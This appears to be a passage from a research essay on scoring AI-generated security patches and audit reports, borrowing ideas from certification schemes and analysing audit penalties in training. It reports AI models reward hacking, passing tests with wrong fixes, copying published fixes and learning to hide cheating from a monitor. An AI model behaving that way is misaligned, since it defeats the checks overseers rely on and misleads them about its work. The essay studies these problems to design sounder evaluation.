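Tests also need to measure false alarms, because an auditor could find every planted flaw by flagging everything. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), three small open models scanned 224 files, and all three flagged harmless code. The researchers scored each model by subtracting its false-alarm rate from the share of real problems it found. An auditor that flags everything or nothing has two equal rates, so it scores zero. That score is appropriate because neither approach is useful. However, human reviewers decided which alarms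 were false, and they could have dismissed a real vulnerability.

### Models as judges

If people are too slow to review everything, another model could do it. The AI Cyber Challenge tested this on only 13 vulnerability reports, five of them invalid. Some teams confirmed a report only when they had a matching exploit, so they had no way to reject the invalid ones. Team Atlanta mistakenly confirmed two of the five. Two teams that relied mainly on a model's judgment got 10 and 9 of the 13 right, compared with the 8 they would have got by answering "valid" every time.

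Three teams also had a model judge some or all of their own patches. Their patches were correct 100%, 84% and 23% of the time, so a model judge doesn't guarantee good results. The 23% is an imperfect measure of the judge, because that team used the judge only for patches written without an exploit and submitted many of its bad patches in bursts.

Judging safety research seems to be harder still. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers had discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, and the benchmark kept only the 92 pairs on which they had strong preferences. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with these verdicts 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing because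 the margin of error with only 92 pairs is about 10 points either way. One reader of the *TASTE* forum post objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion, which might explain part of the low score.

These results apply only partly to code. TASTE measures agreement with people's preferences, and a model can't run a proposal to see whether it works. A model reviewing a patch can compile it, run the exploit and invent new attacks. Researchers can also test its verdicts on patches that people have already classified, such as the 1,702 that Yu and colleagues reviewed.

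An audit report that lists no flaws is closer to the proposals in TASTE. The judge can read which files the auditor examined and which attacks it tried, but must decide for itself whether that was enough. A scorer could test the judge on audits of code with planted flaws, where the scorer knows which of those flaws each audit missed. Until someone runs that test, a model's approval of a report that lists no flaws should be given very little weight.

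## Scoring defensive AI output as a certifier would

A scorer can judge an AI-written patch by taking one step from each certification scheme. In an invented example, a program reads the width and height at the start of an image file and reserves width × height × 4 bytes of memory. The flaw is that it stores this product in 32 bits, so a result of 2^32 or more wraps around to a smaller number.

Suppose a malicious file claims to be 65,536 pixels wide and 16,385 high. The true product is 2^32 + 262,144, so the program reserves only 262,144 bytes, enough for one row. It then writes the other 16,384 rows over memory that belongs to something else. An AI system submits this patch:

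`if (width == 0 || height == 0 || width > 4294967295 / 4 / height) reject();`

It rejects empty images and any image whose size doesn't fit in 32 bits.

### Five steps for one patch

The scorer starts with a bounded claim, like the one a security target sets out under Common Criteria. For a parser, the claim could be that no file up to 100 MB can make version 4.2, built for 64-bit Linux with default settings, read or write outside its buffers. The parser must also still decode every file it used to decode correctly. The claim doesn't cover endless loops or the programs that use the parser.

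The scorer, not the vendor, should write this claim before the AI system writes any code. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes a similar document called a Verification Contract, which a person approves in advance. It lists what the software must demonstrate, the evidence required and the questions still open.

The amount of checking depends on the harm a bad patch could do, as with the design assurance levels for avionics. If the patched parser opens pictures in a messaging app, any stranger can attack it by sending one, so the scorer should apply the strictest checks. If it only converts a photographer's own files, replaying the exploit and running the project's tests may be enough. The scorer also has to set this level, because the AI would pass more easily at a lower one.

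The scorer then runs automated tests in the style of the FIPS 140 algorithm tests. These include the original exploit, the project's own tests, and images just below, at and just above the 32-bit limit. The patch shouldn't change how ordinary files look, so the scorer can use the unpatched parser as the reference for them, decoding 10,000 pictures with both versions and comparing every pixel.

Avionics certification adds tracing and coverage. Tracing requires a link from every changed line to the claim, which would expose an unrelated change. The patch's decision has three conditions, so MC/DC coverage takes four tests: an ordinary image, one with zero width, one with zero height and one that is too large. Coverage should earn no points by itself, since an AI system could rewrite the decision so that it needs fewer tests.

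An independent attacker then gets a fixed budget, an idea from AVA_VAN and its attack-potential points. In this example, the attacker is a named AI model in a fresh session, with the source code, the old exploit, a fuzzer and $500 of computing. After spending $40, it finds that the file's thumbnail goes through a second copy of the multiplication, which the patch didn't change, so the patch fails. The scorer sends the builder the malicious file but not the attacker's tests, so that the builder can't tailor its code to them. Sion and April use the same rule. A second patch corrects both copies and withstands an attack with the full $500 budget.

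The scorer can also estimate d, the chance that this attacker finds a flaw if there is one. Suppose the scorer plants 20 similar flaws in copies of the parser and the attacker finds 12 (60%). If the chance of a flaw in the original parser was 30% before the search, it is about 15% after the attacker searches and finds nothing. Because 20 planted flaws are a small sample, the true d could be from about 36% to 81%, which puts the remaining chance between 8% and 22%.

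Finally, the scorer gives the result an expiry date, like those on EUCC and FIPS 140 certificates. Five years would be too long because AI attackers improve within months, so six months seems more reasonable. The result also lapses when anyone changes the parser. To renew it, the scorer only has to rerun the checks with a current attacker.

| Field | Record for the second patch | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|
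| Claim | No reads or writes outside the buffers for files up to 100 MB; old files decode as before | Common Criteria security target |
| Level | Strictest, because strangers can send files | Avionics design assurance level |
| Tests | All passed, with full MC/DC on the patch | FIPS 140 algorithm tests, avionics coverage |
| Attack | Nothing found for $500 by a named model that finds 12 of 20 planted flaws | AVA_VAN |
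| Not checked | Endless loops, other platforms, programs that use the parser | Sion and April's assurance report |
| Submissions | Two | None of the schemes |
| Expires | June 5, 2027, or at the next change | EUCC and FIPS 140 |

Sion and April would stop at such a report, because nobody has an empirical basis for combining evidence this different into one number. If a scorer needs a number, the best choice is probably the attack budget the patch survived, or zero if it failed any other check. An average would let good coverage make up for a successful attack. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (Goswami, 2026) measured a related mistake, accepting one piece of evidence for a conclusion that needs several together. A method that did this reached unsupported conclusions in 135 of 267 artificial test cases.

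### The case for such a score

A bounded claim defines what counts as a successful attack. If the claim is that the parser never writes outside its buffers, one image that makes it do so refutes the claim, and nobody has to argue about whether the result is a vulnerability. The scorer can also plant flaws that would break exactly this claim, so d has a definite meaning.

An attack budget gives more information than a pass or a fail. A patch that survived $5,000 of attack is better supported than one that survived $50, provided the record names the attacker. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows how much the attacker matters. Rajan asked models to write patches for 49 real programming tasks that would pass the tests but behave differently from the official fix. Claude Sonnet 4 managed this on 22% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 58%,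 with the same tests. The figures were 8% and 22% when only differences on inputs described in the bug report were counted.

Independent testing is an old safeguard, and there is now some evidence that it works for AI systems. Sion and April had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services and write tests for them. A fresh session of the same model then wrote tests from the specification, and added more after reading the code. The researchers planted 46 faults in reference versions of the services. The builder's tests caught 85% of them on average and the fresh session's caught 95%. In one case, the builder correctly tied a payment's identifier to the user instead of the login session but never tested this, so its tests missed a planted fault that tied the identifier to the session.

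The two sets of tests differed on only 12 of the 46 faults, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A model from another company caught 85%, no more than the builder did. That model may have been weaker, so the result doesn't show that using a different model is useless.

### What a million scores would cost

ENISA expects testing a new chip to take three person-months. At that rate, scoring a million outputs would take 250,000 person-years. Even a small training experiment would be impractical. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a single training run in which 40,960 attempts at coding tasks were scored, which would take 10,240 person-years at the same rate.

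A patch takes much less work to evaluate than a chip. But spending one hour of expert time on each of a million patches would take about 500 person-years, so the attacker has to be automated or the scorer has to check a sample. An automated attacker would cost $500 million for a million patches at $500 each, or about $2 million at the $2.09 per vulnerability that Iranmanesh and colleagues paid for repeated attack and repair. The scorer could reserve the $500 attacks for patches where a flaw would do the most harm.

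Sampling makes deterrence harder. Suppose auditors examine 1% of outputs and catch 60% of the flaws in those. The chance of catching any given flaw is 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006. If cutting a corner gains g and the penalty for being caught is P, the expected penalty exceeds the gain only when 0.006 × P is greater than g, so P must exceed about 167 times g.

| Outputs audited | Flaws caught in an audit | Penalty must exceed |
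|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 167 times the gain |
| 1% | 90% | 111 times the gain |
| 10% | 60% | 17 times the gain |
| 100% | 60% | 1.7 times the gain |

This assumes that the cheater keeps the gain when caught. If the cheater loses it, the condition in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) lowers each figure by one, which matters only in the last row.

If a vendor saves $10,000 by skipping a check, the penalty in the first row would have to be $1.67 million, and a small company might go bankrupt instead of paying. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) concludes more generally that when detection is rare, either verification has to improve or some risk will remain that no financial bond can cover.

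The auditors can check some kinds of output more often than others. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), the audit rate depends on what each agent reports. A scorer could audit most of the "no vulnerabilities found" reports, because they are easy to fake, and only a few of the patches that already pass strong automatic tests.

Larger penalties can also weaken the audits. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model one AI system that solves problems and another that audits it. The auditor earns c for catching bad work, pays a for each audit and loses f for a false alarm. When neither side can gain by changing its behavior, the share of good work is

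(c − a) / (c + f)

The solver's penalty does not appear in this formula. With c = 10, a = 1 and f = 2, the share is 75%. If the gap between the solver's reward and its penalty grows tenfold, the share stays at 75% and the auditor checks a tenth as often, because rarer audits deter just as well. Under this model, good work becomes more common when audits take fewer resources or the auditor is rewarded more for each catch.

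The balance is also unstable, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training. In one run on programming problems, the share of wrong answers fell from 62% to 29%; with fixed rewards, it stayed near 60%. On a separate benchmark, the trained model was again wrong less often but declined to answer much more often.

### As a reward in training

The 167-times rule doesn't carry over to a common training method called GRPO. The model answers each task several times, and GRPO reinforces or discourages each answer according to its "advantage", which is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's rewards. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division caps the effect of any penalty. With 16 answers, no advantage can go below −3.75, however large the penalty.

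Suppose one of the 16 answers cheats its way past the test and the other 15 fail honestly. The cheating answer has an advantage of +3.75 if it escapes and −3.75 if an audit catches it. With a 0.6% chance of detection, the average is

0.994 × 3.75 − 0.006 × 3.75 ≈ +3.7

Training would strongly reinforce cheating no matter how large the penalty was. The average turns negative only when audits catch more than half of such cheats. If each audit has a 60% chance of catching a cheat, that means auditing over 83% of them.

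Well-chosen audits can reduce this number. Li and colleagues audited a third of the answers that had passed a weak test, starting with the tasks where the fewest answers had passed, because cheating gains the most there. In three runs, cheating fell to almost nothing within about ten training steps. Random audits with the same penalty and budget rule left it at 36% to 56% of answers. Auditing a tenth of the passing answers was not enough unless the researchers enlarged the correction after the division. Their audits used a full test suite that they treated as reliable, and security has no such suite.

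Training also changes d, the share of flawed patches that the attacker catches. Suppose 10% of patches contain flaws that the attacker always finds and another 10% contain flaws it never finds, so d starts at one half. Training then removes the first kind and leaves the second, or makes it more common, so the average score rises while d falls to zero. Moya, Thornley and Lin observed something similar in small experiments for *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), where the checker accepted more and more answers while the share of correct ones eventually fell.

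Rajan examined 873 patches from an open coding agent's training data, all of which had passed their tests. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that agents obtained published fixes instead of working out their own. Passing the tests this way earns the same reward in training as a real repair, so the model learns to do it more.

How the trainer responds to cheating makes a large difference. When Lu and colleagues did nothing, 83% of a small model's answers to new tasks ended up being exploits. They then penalized answers whose reasoning and code were flagged as suspicious by a second model acting as a monitor. This did not help, because the trained model learned to disguise its cheating, and the monitor soon caught less than 1% of it.

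Penalizing the cheats visible at runtime almost eliminated them, as did repairing the faulty tests during training. The model trained on repaired tests solved 47% of new tasks at least once in eight tries, compared with 38% for the model trained with the penalty and 22% for the one trained with no countermeasure.

Reports of no flaws need a different reward. In the training task of *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model examines a short program and earns 0.3 points for answering "correct", even if the program has a bug. It earns r points for an input that exposes a real bug and nothing for a false alarm. If r is 1, submitting a suspected bug has a higher expected score than answering "correct" only when the chance of being right is above 30%. If r is 10, that threshold falls to 3%, which encourages guessing. Whatever r is, a model can earn 0.3 points every time by answering "correct" without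 looking at the program.

A scorer of security audits would do better to reward finding planted flaws, penalize false alarms, and give no credit for a clean report on real code.

### As a gate before deployment

The same score is more trustworthy as a gate because the scorer makes one decision per patch and can spend longer on it, and a person can review disputed evidence. If the scorer also keeps the gate's attacker out of training, the AI system cannot learn what that attacker misses.

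Repeated submissions can undo this advantage. If a flawed patch has a 40% chance of passing and the AI system submits five different flawed patches, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. This assumes that the attacker's misses are independent, but some increase is likely even if they aren't. The record therefore includes the number of submissions. A scorer could also raise the attack budget after each failure.

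A gate can also block good work. In Sion and April's study, every final program was correct, but a gate that blocked programs for any failing test blocked 14 of 15. Most of these blocks came from a mistake in the researchers' software, which ran some tests without the inputs they needed. After they corrected it, the gate still blocked eight. When they ignored tests that the reference version also failed, it blocked two. They could not measure how many bad programs the gate would stop, because the builder wrote none.

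Checking tests against a reference is harder for a new vulnerability because no correct patch exists yet. Rajan found that 62% of the tests a model wrote to catch wrong patches also failed on the correct patch, so a person has to check the failing tests before rejecting a patch.

In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) doubt that any check before deployment can establish that software will do what people want. They argue that written requirements leave out things people want, and that test conditions differ from real ones. In one example, an AI agent asked to speed up a data-storage program made it six times faster by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them, and the program still passed every correctness test. Krentsel and colleagues want developers to use evidence from deployment to revise the requirements and the tests.

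That is a good reason to keep watching a patch after release. It is a weaker objection to using a gate for the image parser, where the claim about memory is easy to state and most of the uncertainty is about the search. The score seems usable now as a gate for narrow patches like this one, but using it as the main reward in training is much riskier.

### Proposals to automate the rest

Some researchers want to automate the paperwork and the review as well as the attacks. Much of this work concerns assurance cases, which are structured arguments that link each safety claim to its evidence and can run to several hundred pages. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) proposes that language models review these cases against formal criteria. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) would let models draft the safety analysis of car chips, but only with a database that links each requirement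 to its implementation, tests and evidence, because the risk of invented content is otherwise unacceptable.

*Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) proposes combining language models with programs that monitor a system while it runs, and argues that certification rules should accept the results as evidence alongside traditional tests. For software that changes every day, Patel suggests that a certifier could certify the process that produces each version and examine a sample of versions, or could certify a small, stable core. Patel also suggests graded or machine-readable certificates, but doubts that purchasing departments would read the extra information.

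These proposals differ mainly in how much they trust a model's judgment. Sion and April leave the release decision to a person, and Krentsel and colleagues want people to keep authority over high-stakes decisions. Agarwal and colleagues train the auditor alongside the system it checks, though in their experiments they use real tests to determine who was right. That seems the better approach for security work too. A language model can suggest an attack or draft an argument, but credit should depend on something the scorer can run.

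*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of training methods, notes that vulnerability detection and repair often lack a reliable signal from running the code. For repairs, it recommends rewarding similarity to a known fix. That could score a faulty fix almost as highly as a correct one. The faulty plexus-utils fix, for example, lacked only a slash that would have kept files out of the neighboring folder.

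### Where the score fails

Documents used to have some value as evidence because they were expensive to produce. A vendor that had paid for a hundred pages of design description had probably thought about the design. An AI system can write those pages in minutes for code it has barely analyzed, so the scorer should give credit only for results it can reproduce. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) finds a similar rule in DO-178C, which requires evidence to demonstrate the property in question and survive independent review.

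Reproducing the results exposes invented ones, but it doesn't show whether the right thing was tested or proved. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved with a machine checker. One part derived keys with elements in the wrong order and still passed every proof. A person or an independent model has to compare the claim with what the software is for, and either can miss such a mistake.

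An AI system that writes its own claim can make it so narrow that it is almost certainly true. "This file no longer crashes the parser" would have been true of the first patch, even though that patch left the thumbnail open to attack. The scorer can prevent this by setting one claim for every patch of the same kind, as US protection profiles do for products. Somebody still has to write those claims for each kind of software. Goswami's method finds the cheapest sufficient evidence once the required properties are known, but Goswami leaves finding those properties as an open problem. Official fixes used as references can be wrong too. In 15 of the cases Rajan reviewed, the agent's patch followed the task description more closely than the official fix did.

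Flaws that the attacker misses are the most serious problem, because training can make them more common. The scorer can rotate attackers, keep one out of training and repair the tests whenever somebody discovers a cheat. Lu and colleagues automated such repairs, accepting a new version of the tests only if it blocked the cheat and still passed known good solutions. With a similar rule, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes. But both methods start from a cheat that somebody has detected, so a patch keeps its good score if no attacker finds its flaw.

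The true outcome may also be known only years later. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites a study of the OpenBSD operating system in which vulnerabilities had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) reports averages of 847 to 1,473 days, or about two to four years, across collections of open-source software. By then the developers will probably have replaced the AI system that wrote the patch, so it will be too late to use the outcome to train that system. None of the proposals discussed here trains a model directly on these delayed outcomes.

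Flaws found later can help correct the scorer. Suppose the scorer gave each of 1,000 patches a 15% chance of still containing a flaw, and within three years people had found flaws in 300 of them. The scorer overestimated how likely the checks were to catch a flaw, underestimated how common flaws were, or both, and should be less confident in similar patches. Scoring old software whose flaws have since become public gives a quicker answer, though a model may have learned about those flaws from its training data.

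Flaws in just 50 of the patches would tell the scorer much less, because perhaps nobody had looked closely at the other 950.
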